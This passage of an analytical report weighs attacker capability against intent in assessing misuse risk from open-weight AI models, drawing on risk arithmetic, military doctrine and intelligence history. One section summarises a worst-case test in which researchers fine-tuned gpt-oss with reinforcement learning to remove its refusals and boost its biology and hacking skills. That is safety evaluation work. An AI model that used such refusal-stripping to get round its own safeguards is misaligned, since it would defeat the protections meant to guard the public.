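Of the six attributes, time horizon is the closest to intent. Zhang defines it as how long an actor pursues a harmful objective, including preparation, not how much time the actor has. Someone with a free year who gave up after a weekend would get T2. Motive helps explain the codes for both the researcher, who gets T4 for several months of committed effort, and the gang, which gets T2 because it wants a quick payoff.

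It would still be a poor measure of determination. For physical attacks, Zhang used a database of American terrorism in which 272 of 1,360 cases had usable dates. About 5% of those 272 involved less than a day of planning, and a quarter involved 286 days or more. Some of that difference presumably reflects the type of attack, since a bombing usually takes more preparation than a stabbing.

For hacking, the figures come from the security company Mandiant and measure how long intruders were inside a network before anyone detected them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. This time depends on the victim's alertness as well as the intruder's patience, and it leaves out preparation before the break-in. AI may also speed up preparation, which could move an attacker down a tier or two without making them less determined.

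Analysts also can't infer much about an attacker's restraint from its persistence. A gang might spend six months preparing a ransom attack and still take care not to kill anyone. If an analyst adds a separate rating for intent, it should probably focus on what the attacker is willing to do, to avoid counting persistence twice.

### The practical case for tiers

The best argument for tiers is that a laboratory can turn them into test conditions. It can imitate the radicalised researcher by recruiting people with graduate training in biology and limiting their money and equipment. It can imitate an attacker with S4 skills by retraining the model to remove its refusals, as OpenAI did in its worst-case tests. Intent is harder to test because no laboratory can recruit people who want to start an epidemic, and volunteers who pretended to want one would reveal little about those who do.

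The details of such tests can change the results considerably. A model that fails a task on its first five attempts may succeed within a hundred, and whether a hundred is realistic depends on the attacker's time and money. Zhang cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that models succeeded at hacking tasks more often when testers let them process more text. A test that allows few attempts or little text could therefore underestimate what a well-funded gang would achieve.

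Shared tiers would also make it easier to compare AI companies' results. If one company tested undergraduates and another tested PhDs, both might report the same amount of uplift, and a reader who didn't know about the difference could wrongly conclude that their models were equally dangerous. Zhang compares the problem to ratings of companies' environmental and social performance. The correlations between six agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies measured different things.

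Under the proposed remedy, developers would use all six attributes to describe their assumed attackers in their safety policies, then report how each test represented those attackers. An independent body would check both the descriptions and the reports and keep a public register. Developers would commit to a profile before seeing the results, which would make it harder to choose a conveniently weak attacker afterwards.

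Capability is also easier to observe than intent, but this advantage is smaller before a release, because a laboratory that can check a volunteer's degree still can't check the skills of somebody who will download the model next year. The developer has to assume an attacker for the test, whether it specifies a motive or a budget. Another laboratory can at least reproduce a budget, or argue that it is too low.

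Much of the language in current policies still lacks that advantage. RAND places "well-resourced terrorist organizations" at a level where one operation costs up to $1 million, while the "well-resourced team" in Anthropic's footnote has millions of dollars.

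## What does the arithmetic show about a model release?

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) argues that few people have the expertise to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still have both the expertise and the wish to use it. The paper cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. If a model could advise a novice as well as a human expert can, everyone with access to the model would have that expertise, including people who already wanted such a weapon.

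In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. Exceptions such as Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher suspected of the anthrax attacks of 2001, are rare. Amodei worries that AI will break the correlation by giving a violent loner the skills of a virologist.

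Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection, that violent people may not use the help. Making a pathogen could take months of patient work even with good advice, and the result might infect its maker. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds that nobody can aim or time a virus, so a bomb or a gun serves almost any practical goal better. Amodei replies that this reluctance is flimsy protection, because motives change and one willing person could be enough. The objection seems to show that attempts would be rare, but rare attempts can still matter a great deal if each could kill thousands.

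### An invented example

This is partly a dispute about numbers. An analyst can set them out by estimating the expected harm from each type of actor:

*expected harm per year = number of actors × yearly chance of an attempt × chance of success × harm per success*

The chance that an attacker makes an attempt depends mostly on intent, and the chance that it succeeds depends mostly on capability. The harm depends on both, because a gang that wants a ransom and a sect that wants mass death would use the same skills differently.

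A model release mainly raises the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. The expected harm it adds is then the number of actors, times the chance that each one tries, times the harm from a successful attack, times the increase in the chance of success. If one actor is a hundred times as likely as another to try, the same increase in the chance of success adds a hundred times as much expected harm, other things being equal.

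All the numbers in this table are invented. Arrows show the change from before a release to after it.

| Actor type | Actors | Yearly chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.80 → 0.85 | 100,000 | 200 → 212.5 | 12.5 |
| Small groups set on mass killing | 20 | 0.05 | 0.002 → 0.01 | 10,000 | 20 → 100 | 80 |
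| Criminals | 2,000 | 1 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.05 | 30 → 40 | 10 |

Expected deaths are averages, and the toll in a typical year may be very different. The initial figure of 200 for states comes from a 1-in-500 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The figure of 30 for criminals is closer to a steady yearly toll, since it comes from 600 successful attacks a year, with one death for every 20 attacks.

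States have the highest expected deaths both before and after the release, but small groups account for 80 of the 102.5 added deaths. If the "before" figures already include the help available from existing models, the last column is the marginal risk of the release.

A developer that looked only at capability would instead worry most about the criminals, whose chance of success rises by ten percentage points, compared with five for the states and less than one for the small groups. But each percentage point adds 100 expected deaths a year for the small groups, 2.5 for the states and 1 for the criminals. Karnofsky's suggested danger point for a model is roughly a better than 10% chance that someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months could produce and release a catastrophic weapon. This also leaves out how many such people would try, though it specifies the chance of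 success and the rough size of the harm.

Assuming the worst about everyone also skews the comparison. If every state and every small group were certain to attempt an attack each year, the release would add 25,000 expected deaths from states and 1,600 from small groups. States would look like the main concern by far, but only because of an assumption about intent that nobody believes.

### Small changes in willingness

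The ranking in the example depends on numbers that nobody can measure well. If the release also doubled the states' yearly chance of an attempt from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, perhaps by making an attack harder to trace, their expected deaths would rise to 425. That is more than everyone else's combined, and the increase of 225 is also the largest. A smaller rise, to about 1 in 1,500, would be enough for the states' increase to match the small groups' 80, and no intelligence agency could reliably tell a 1-in-1,500 chance from a 1-in-2,000 chance.

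The figure for small groups is just as sensitive to its inputs. If their yearly chance of an attempt is 0.005 instead of 0.05, the release adds only 8 deaths from their attacks, the fewest of the three.

The formula also leaves out deaths from accidents. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, treats help to state weapons programmes as a separate danger from help to novices, partly because more programmes could mean more chances of releasing a weapon by accident. A state that never intended to attack anyone could still cause an epidemic this way.

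Even a reliable total would not be enough to decide whether to publish a model. Karnofsky notes that a risk might be large enough to justify tighter security around a closed model but not large enough to justify giving up the benefits of open weights.

### Why ordered scores cannot be multiplied

The example multiplies probabilities and numbers of deaths, for which twice the number means twice the amount, whereas scores on a capability–intent matrix show only which level is higher. A 4 for intent ranks above a 3, but nothing in Cragin and Daly's definitions makes it a third larger.

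The tie at 12 between FARC (4 for intent, 3 for capability) and Hizballah (3 and 4) depends on labelling the levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With the same evidence about both groups, an analyst could relabel the intent levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps their order, and FARC would lead by 24 to 16. Relabelling the capability levels instead would put Hizballah ahead by 24 to 16.

Five-point scales also compress large differences. In the invented example, a criminal is 2,000 times as likely as a state to attempt an attack in a given year, but a score of 5 is only five times a score of 1.

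The risk analyst Tony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined a related tool, the grid that rates hazards by frequency and severity. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats his example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the weekly spill would get a worse rating for severity, so the grid would rate it as the higher risk. Yet the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel.

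Cox also found that such grids can do worse than chance when the more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. The same can happen with capability and intent. Suppose an analyst could measure both exactly on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two scores added up to 0.75 for every attacker. An attacker at 0.40 and 0.35 is in the lower half of both scales, so a grid divided into quarters gives it the lowest priority. An attacker at 0.60 and 0.15 is in the upper half of one scale, so it gets a higher priority. But multiplying capability by intent gives 0.14 for the first attacker and only 0.09 for the second. In fact, every attacker in the lowest quarter has a larger product than every attacker in the mixed quarters. The grid would therefore put any two attackers from these different priority levels in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would get the order right half the time.

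Real attackers won't follow such a neat pattern. But if Amodei is right that ability and motive tend not to occur together, analysts of biological weapons are working with the kind of data that a grid works badly on.

### When averages hide the overlap

Correlation is still a problem when real probabilities are multiplied instead of scores. In a second article, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008), Cox criticised a formula that American agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure, partly because it ignored correlations between its factors.

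Multiplying average intent by average capability can overstate expected harm when the groups willing to attack are not the ones able to succeed, which is the two-populations argument. In another invented set of 20 small groups, ten are skilled and would have a 2% chance of success, but would never attack. The other ten each have a 10% yearly chance of attempting an attack but no chance of success. The true expected harm is zero. An analyst who used averages for all 20 groups would multiply a 5% chance of an attempt by a 1% chance of success and, at 10,000 deaths per success, get 100 expected deaths a year across the 20 groups.

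Now suppose a release gives the unskilled groups the same 2% chance of success as the others. The true figure rises from 0 to 200, but the figure based on averages rises only from 100 to 200, so the analyst would see half of the increase. The analyst can correct this by splitting actors into types that are fairly uniform in both willingness and skill, as the first example did by separating states, small groups and criminals. Each of those types could still contain a similar split.

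### Attackers who react

Unlike earthquakes, attackers look for weaknesses and change their plans. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which an attacker chooses between two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. A defender who expects the attacker to choose B might spend the whole budget defending against it, which would cut the deaths from B to 100,000. Splitting the budget would cut the deaths from either plan to 200,000.

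Suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it learns B will fail and tries A instead. Concentrating the defender's budget on B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting it saves 576,000. The defender estimated the chances of success correctly but ignored what the attacker could learn. A published model might make that kind of research easier, and the developer could not observe the research.

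A committee of the US National Research Council raised a similar problem in its 2008 review of a computer model that the Department of Homeland Security had used to assess 28 biological agents. The department's experts had estimated the probability of each choice a terrorist might make, and the model treated those choices as random events. The committee called this treatment of terrorists a fundamental problem because, in its view, the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also found mathematical mistakes, and it advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until the deficiencies were corrected.

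The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained instead that the department's process emphasised vulnerabilities and severe scenarios, with little attention to what was known about adversaries' intent and capability. Both criticisms can be right, because the committee wanted analysts to work out terrorists' choices from their objectives, and to do that they need to know what those objectives are.

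### When capability creates intent

The first example held the small groups' chance of an attempt fixed while their chance of success rose. That assumption is doubtful, since people are more likely to try something that might work. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some threshold. If a release raises the chance past that threshold, the attacker will act, even with the same goals as before. If the small groups' chance of an attempt also doubled in the example, the expected deaths from their attacks after the release would be 200 instead of 100.

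Righetti (2025) includes such an effect in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI that models epidemics started by individuals or groups of up to five people. He estimated how many people could make a suitable virus, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack was to cause an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. He then considered a future AI system that enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped with planning the attack.

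Righetti put the number of people who could engineer such a virus, and avoid being stopped, at about 89,000 without the AI system and 981,000 with it. He assumed that most of the newly capable people would be much less willing than today's experts. Among capable biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, about 0.3 in a million would try each year, with or without the AI. With the AI, the share would double from 0.03 to 0.06 in a million among capable science and engineering graduates, and from 0.01 to 0.02 among other capable people. Multiplying out his central estimates suggests that this doubling accounts for about half of the added risk, which a developer would miss if it measured uplift perfectly but held willingness constant.

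More information can also discourage attackers. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker who can research both plans attacks only 72% of the time, because they sometimes learn that neither will work. A would-be poisoner who learned from a model that his plan was hopeless might give up, though the model might also help him find a better plan.

### Ranges, games and sorting

One reply to these criticisms is to give ranges instead of single figures. With the AI system, Righetti's central estimate rises from 2,000 expected deaths a year to 14,000, and his 90% range rises from 146–35,000 to 1,200–305,000. Much of the uncertainty is common to both estimates, such as whether an epidemic would kill a hundred thousand people or ten million, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean the AI system might make no difference. Expected deaths rise seven- to ninefold at the bottom, middle and top of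 the ranges.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median rose from 2,000 to 8,000, a smaller but still fourfold increase. Agreement among people who reviewed the same model is only modest evidence that it is right. But a reader who thinks Righetti has overestimated willingness can change that number and recalculate the result, which nobody can do with a score of 4 out of 5. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that insurance underwriters make such estimates from detailed scenarios.

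Brown and Cox go further and suggest listing the probabilities for each attack that are consistent with what the defender knows, rather than settling on one, then choosing the action whose worst expected result is least bad. In their two-plan example, the chance that the attacker chooses plan A could be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what it can research. More precise estimates are worth getting only if they could change the decision.

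Game models account for how attackers react to a defence. Cox recommended models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence. The National Research Council's committee offered three alternatives, including a game-theoretic one. A developer could use such a model to predict what each type of attacker would do if the weights were public and what it would do if they weren't. This replaces a guess about how often someone will attack with an assumption about what that person wants, which is still a judgement about intent. The developer is also in a weaker position than the defender in most of these games, because it cannot take back the weights after seeing how attackers respond.

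The third reply is that a matrix is only for sorting. Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends risk matrices, accepts that they can produce misleading ratings when inexperienced or biased people use them. Cragin and Daly plotted their groups without multiplying the scores, so the complaint about multiplication doesn't apply to them. Cox's complaint about negative correlation partly applies, because anyone who treats the quarters as a ranking will wrongly place the attacker at 0.40 and 0.35 below the one at 0.60 and 0.15.

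A developer can more safely use the quarters as descriptions of what to watch for. Groups that are both hostile and capable are Cragin and Daly's highest priority, but a release may add relatively little to their chance of success if they could already carry out the attack. It may add much more for groups that are hostile but weak, so the developer should usually look at those groups first. The developer should also ask whether the release could make capable but unwilling actors, such as the states in the example, more willing to attack, since a small change in their willingness could outweigh everything else.

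## Why do defence planners often set intent aside?

Many defence planners have followed the rule of preparing for what an enemy can do, whatever they think it wants to do. Napoleon told generals to foresee everything the enemy might do and to have the means ready to counter it. Vego (2018) uses this maxim as an epigraph in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*. Developers who rate attackers by capability alone apply much the same rule.

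### The rule in military doctrine

American military intelligence officers turned the rule into a procedure. Smith described it for the CIA early in the Cold War in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*. An officer studied the enemy's troops, weapons and supplies, then listed every course of action the enemy could physically take that would affect the commander's mission. Strict versions of the doctrine forbade officers to drop an important item from the list because it seemed unlikely. Some teachers held that even the commander had to treat every item as certain, though Smith doubted that any good commander had ever done so. Critics replied in the CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* that, under the doctrine, officers were also meant to rate how likely the enemy was to use each capability, if they had enough information.

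These lists left out anything the commander might do to stop the enemy. Smith called such capabilities "gross" and thought policymakers also needed estimates of "net" capabilities, which take resistance into account. For example, the Soviet Union had the gross capability to start a general war, even if the West's response would have made starting one suicidal.

From 1929, the US Navy gave intent more weight by teaching its officers to work out the enemy's "probable intentions". Hone (2018), in *What Today's Army Can Learn from the Interwar Navy About Mission Command*, argues that this drew their attention to the enemy's most likely move and away from its most dangerous ones, and encouraged them to judge the enemy's intentions by their own navy's capabilities. The pamphlet *Sound Military Decision* later replaced this approach.

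Planners never fully adopted the rule. Rector, an army major who studied the US Army's planning process, found that planners often built their plans around one predicted enemy action, either the most likely or the most dangerous.

### Planning without a named enemy

When the Soviet Union collapsed, American planners lost the enemy they had spent forty years preparing to fight. The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) proposed a "capabilities-based" approach. The department reasoned that it could not know which countries or groups would threaten the United States decades later, but that it could anticipate how they might fight. In DVIDS's *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says*, an official said that lists of possible enemies did not matter, because planners could forecast dangers such as terrorism, missile attacks and cyberwarfare without them.

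The official described 1990s planning as threat-based. But the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute dated the move towards capability-based planning to the early 1990s, so the change was probably more gradual than the department suggested.

Defence planners have a good reason to set intent aside, because they plan far ahead. A government that orders a warship will use it for decades, and nobody can say what another country's leaders will want over that time.

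### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have a similar rule. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A designer who follows the principle doesn't have to guess how good the enemy's spies are. The assumption also adds little work, because changing a key is much easier than replacing a whole cipher.

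Developers who test open models also assume that the attacker has the whole system. But a cryptographer still has a secret key, while a developer that publishes a model's weights keeps no part of the model secret. The assumption helps the cryptographer build a cipher that stays secure anyway, but it may only show the developer how much damage a release could do.

### Testing the argument

The case for setting intent aside runs roughly as follows:

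1. Intent is hidden and an enemy can fake it, whereas outsiders can count forces.
2. Intent can change quickly, whereas forces take years to build.
3. Trusting a hostile country costs more than preparing for an attack that never comes.
4. A planner should therefore prepare for whatever an enemy could do.

Smith agreed that intent is harder to establish. Analysts can usually show that a country is physically unable to do something, but rarely that it is politically or morally unable. In his view, few people would have predicted that the Yugoslav leader Tito would turn against Stalin, or that the United States would abandon isolationism.

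Capability can be hard to establish too. In 2001 the Department of Defense admitted that ballistic missiles had spread faster than intelligence agencies had estimated, and it doubted that it could predict how quickly adversaries would acquire weapons of mass destruction. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, recalls that by the 2003 invasion of Iraq, most Americans believed that Saddam Hussein had such weapons. He did not, so they were wrong about his capability. Capability is even harder to assess when the enemy is a small group in a rented laboratory.

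The claim that intentions can change faster than capabilities is stronger. According to Stigler, the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew from 3,322 warheads during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 to about 45,000 in 1986, an average of roughly 1,700 a year. A coup, by contrast, can change a government's aims overnight. Glaser (1997) notes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors to their current goals, so a country can never be sure that a peaceful neighbour will stay peaceful.

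Intent often stays the same for a long time. As Stigler points out, experts have made dire predictions about North Korea for decades, yet the peninsula has had no large-scale war since 1953. But planners care about whether an enemy could change its mind faster than their own country could rearm. A country that could raise an army in a month could safely wait for signs of hostility. The argument for setting intent aside also assumes that capability changes slowly, which may not be true once a developer publishes a powerful model.

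Whether a planner can set intent aside depends on how much the preparation costs. Suppose an attack would do $100 billion of damage and preparing for it would prevent all of that damage. If the preparation costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. The planner doesn't need a precise estimate of intent, because almost any plausible estimate leads to the same decision. If the preparation costs $50 billion, the chance has to be above 50%, and the planner needs to know much more about what the enemy wants.

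An AI developer can likewise sensibly test a model against a hypothetical attacker without asking whether the attacker exists, because testing takes fairly few resources. Withholding the model has a large downside, since users lose the benefits of open weights.

### Defences that alarm the other side

Preparing for the worst can also make an enemy more hostile. The political scientist Robert Jervis developed this idea in a 1978 article on the "security dilemma", in which many of the steps a country takes to protect itself make other countries less safe. The other countries arm in response, and countries that wanted only security can end up in an arms race or even a war. Stigler's example is the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It was purely defensive, but the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev feared that a country behind such a shield could attack without risking retaliation.

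In Jervis's account, the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when countries can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Glaser objects to assuming the worst about ambiguous weapons. If a peaceful country and an aggressive one would be equally likely to buy a tank, the purchase is no evidence of aggression. A rival that thought there was a 20% chance of aggression before the purchase should still think so afterwards. If it treats the purchase as proof of hostility, it may adopt a needlessly provocative policy.

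The security dilemma is less of a problem for an AI developer, since keeping a model closed doesn't give a terrorist a reason to seek a pathogen. It could matter between governments, because a country without access to the leading models might fear what its rivals are doing with them and hurry to build its own.

### Threat inflation and the one percent doctrine

Planners who concentrate on worst cases can also come to believe that those cases are likely. Stigler argues that President Kennedy exaggerated the danger of Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and even, and some estimates of the deaths from a nuclear exchange exceeded 200 million. If war had meant such an exchange, even a one-in-three chance implies about 67 million expected deaths. Yet the United States later lived with a Soviet arsenal more than ten times as large.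 This suggests that Kennedy took an enormous risk to remove a tolerable threat, although the country may have been lucky to avoid war in the later period. Stigler says he is leaning towards scepticism to balance a literature that mostly favours confrontation.

The "one percent doctrine" is an extreme form of worst-case planning. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in his 2006 book of that name that Vice-President Dick Cheney set out the idea in 2001, after hearing that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance this was true, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

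A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths is 1,000 expected deaths, which is reason enough for a serious response. Treating that chance as a certainty raises the expected toll to 100,000 and could justify a response that itself killed tens of thousands. The doctrine also spreads resources thinly, because a government facing 100 such threats would have to respond fully to all of them, though it should expect only about one to be real. It goes further than the military rule by assuming the enemy's capability as well as its intent, even though al-Qaeda might have wanted a bomb and been unable to build one.

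Planning without a specific enemy in mind can also lead a government to buy the wrong weapons. USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) gives the example of a short-range stealth fighter. It could be very useful in Europe, where NATO has plenty of airfields, but a bomber would be more useful against China because distances in the Pacific are so long. This is a fair criticism of plans that don't specify where the enemy is, though planners could fix the problem by studying geography rather than intent.

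### The hidden judgement of intent

Even planners who say they ignore intent have to decide whose capabilities to worry about. Smith found that a complete list of what foreign countries could do would be far too long to use, so analysts shorten it by asking what each country might want. In his example, Britain could easily have conquered Iceland, and this would have affected American security, but American analysts left it out because it served no British purpose in peacetime. Smith was right to specify peacetime, because Britain had occupied Iceland in 1940 to keep it out of German hands.

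Smith kept a few unlikely actions on the list, such as a Soviet decision to start a general war, because they would be so serious. He was willing to reject many possibilities as improbable but none as impossible. This seems a better rule than ignoring intent, since analysts can take the conquest of Iceland off the list while keeping nuclear war on it.

The Department of Defense also took intent into account in its 2001 report on planning without a named enemy. The first goal listed was to reassure "allies and friends", and the department asked for better intelligence on adversaries' intentions. Britain and France both have nuclear missiles that could destroy American cities, but the United States doesn't plan to fight them. The USNI News essay names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the only adversary countries worth considering. Ranking countries by military strength alone wouldn't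 produce that list, because France would come well above North Korea.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the rule to gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published its weights in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and at least $1 million worth of computing power. This attacker could retrain the model extensively but not build one like it from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's most effective internal methods.

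The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for the behaviour its trainers want. Rewarding it for complying with dangerous requests cut its refusals to almost zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and to answer specialist questions, some of which required it to find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles that involve breaking into software or cracking codes, and blocked websites that gave away the solutions.

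The researchers compared gpt-oss's biology results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with those of o3, a closed model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means that a model can meaningfully help novices. For hacking, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3.

| Test of the retrained model | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
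|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge about biological threats | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in biological protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
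| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

Zhang's figure of 1.2 points below o3 on the practical knowledge test may be for a version without the extra training. The retrained model beat the human expert baseline on long answers but did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to reach a 75% success rate. They thought well-resourced attackers might make that many attempts when searching public code for weaknesses, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. So the same capability could be more useful to some attackers than others, depending on how much they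 mind being noticed.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish the model.

This was a serious test, but it wasn't quite the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider other kinds of tampering, such as merging a model with another or removing parts of it. On the other hand, Wallace's team did not retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was.

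A series of releases could also add up to a large risk even if each seems harmless compared with the one before. If ten successive releases each raised a novice's chance of success by one percentage point, the total increase would be ten points. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

Such tests are still rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* states that, to its authors' knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of retraining test before release. Tse and colleagues argue that the test should be required before any open release. Far stronger open models have appeared since August 2025, so the gpt-oss results don't show what an attacker could do now. Zhang notes that by December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning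 tests.

Like the uplift trials, OpenAI's test didn't measure how many people with a million dollars and the right skills would want to use a model for mass killing, or what restraints they would accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. The test also didn't measure net capability in Smith's sense, because it didn't account for vaccines, police work or software updates.

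These gaps mattered less for gpt-oss because the model added so little to what attackers could already do. In the 2026 version of the study, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the net new harm from releasing it was limited. Capability tests can reasonably support that conclusion when the added capability is close to zero, because even a fairly large number of willing attackers would then gain little. If the retrained model had been far ahead of every other open model, OpenAI would have needed to estimate who would use it and for what.

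## How well have analysts judged intent?

Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to estimate who wants to attack and how far they would go. Their record is better than their famous failures suggest, but most of the systematic evidence comes from forecasts of world politics, so it is weak evidence of how well analysts judge the intent of unknown people acting in small groups.

### Evidence of intent

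Analysts infer intent from what people say and do. Private conversations are among the most direct evidence, but collecting them takes a lot of work. Vandepeer describes Operation Rhyme, in which MI5, the British Security Service, investigated a group planning bombings in the UK. Fifteen surveillance teams provided round-the-clock coverage for six weeks, and staff spent 25,000 hours monitoring and transcribing. Courts later convicted eight people. An agency can do this only for a few suspects, and only after something else has drawn its attention to them.

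Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, told the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks that intercepts sometimes reveal intentions but are no substitute for a source high in the organisation.

Public statements are relatively easy to collect. Osama bin Laden called acquiring chemical and nuclear weapons a "religious duty", and analysts took this as evidence that al-Qaeda wanted them. But a leader may lie, and may not speak for every member. Jemaah Islamiyah's members, for example, were divided over the group's direction.

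Preparations can reveal intent too. In another MI5 investigation, Operation Crevice, police found 600 kilograms of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser used in bombs, in a London storage unit. The find helped to convict five men who had not yet built a bomb. The men who tried to bomb London on 21 July 2005 used hydrogen peroxide and flour, which would have looked much less suspicious. One of the five bombers apparently changed his mind and dumped his bomb in a bin, so even an analyst who knew the whole plan would have wrongly expected him to go through with it.

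Analysts also rely on past conduct, particularly after an attack. In 2003 the Australian security service, ASIO, cited al-Qaeda's bombings in Kenya and Riyadh as proof that the group still had the intent and capability to attack again. Vandepeer objects that an attack can make the next one harder by using up a group's members and leading to tighter security.

To judge a government's intent, many scholars recommend looking for costly signals, actions that a state with other intentions would be reluctant to take. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and that a peaceful rival would withdraw its troops from a neighbouring country half the time, but an aggressive one only a tenth of the time. If the troops leave, the chance that the rival is peaceful rises from 50% to 83%. A promise that both kinds of rival would make equally often should not change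 the analyst's estimate.

### What leaders and agencies pay attention to

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo tested whether governments reason this way in her 2013 paper *In the Eye of the Beholder*. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: how Britain viewed Nazi Germany in the 1930s, how the United States viewed the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency, and how it did so during Ronald Reagan's second term.

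Leaders often relied on personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain took Hitler's private assurances seriously, and Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped convince him that Soviet aims had changed. Officials also interpreted costly signals differently, largely according to their existing beliefs. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still saw the Soviet Union as expansionist despite Gorbachev's concessions. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw it as merely opportunistic even after it invaded Afghanistan.

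Intelligence agencies mostly judged intent by counting weapons. Britain's military chiefs inferred Germany's plans from the pace of its rearmament, and in April 1938 they wrongly estimated that its army would not be ready for war before January 1942. The British military attaché in Berlin also relied on military readiness, but that November he correctly predicted war in the autumn of 1939, when he expected German forces to be at their most efficient.

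The American estimates were partly circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project the size of future Soviet forces, then used the projected forces to infer Soviet intentions. An estimate made this way can seem to be based on hard numbers when it is partly based on a guess.

Yarhi-Milo did not assess whether the judgements were correct, so her study doesn't show whether personal impressions or weapons counts work better. Chamberlain and Reagan both trusted what they learned in meetings, with very different results.

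### Cuba, Israel and Ukraine

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. They knew it was sending weapons there but thought the weapons were meant to defend Fidel Castro's government, since a missile base would have been a much bigger risk than Soviet leaders usually took. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected otherwise, because the new anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba would make sense if they were protecting something important. The first nuclear missiles had already arrived, and an American spy plane photographed their sites on 14 October.

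Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later argued that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had made the real mistake by misjudging how the United States would react. Khrushchev did have to remove the missiles, which partly supports Kent's argument. But the analysts' job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, even when he was making a mistake.

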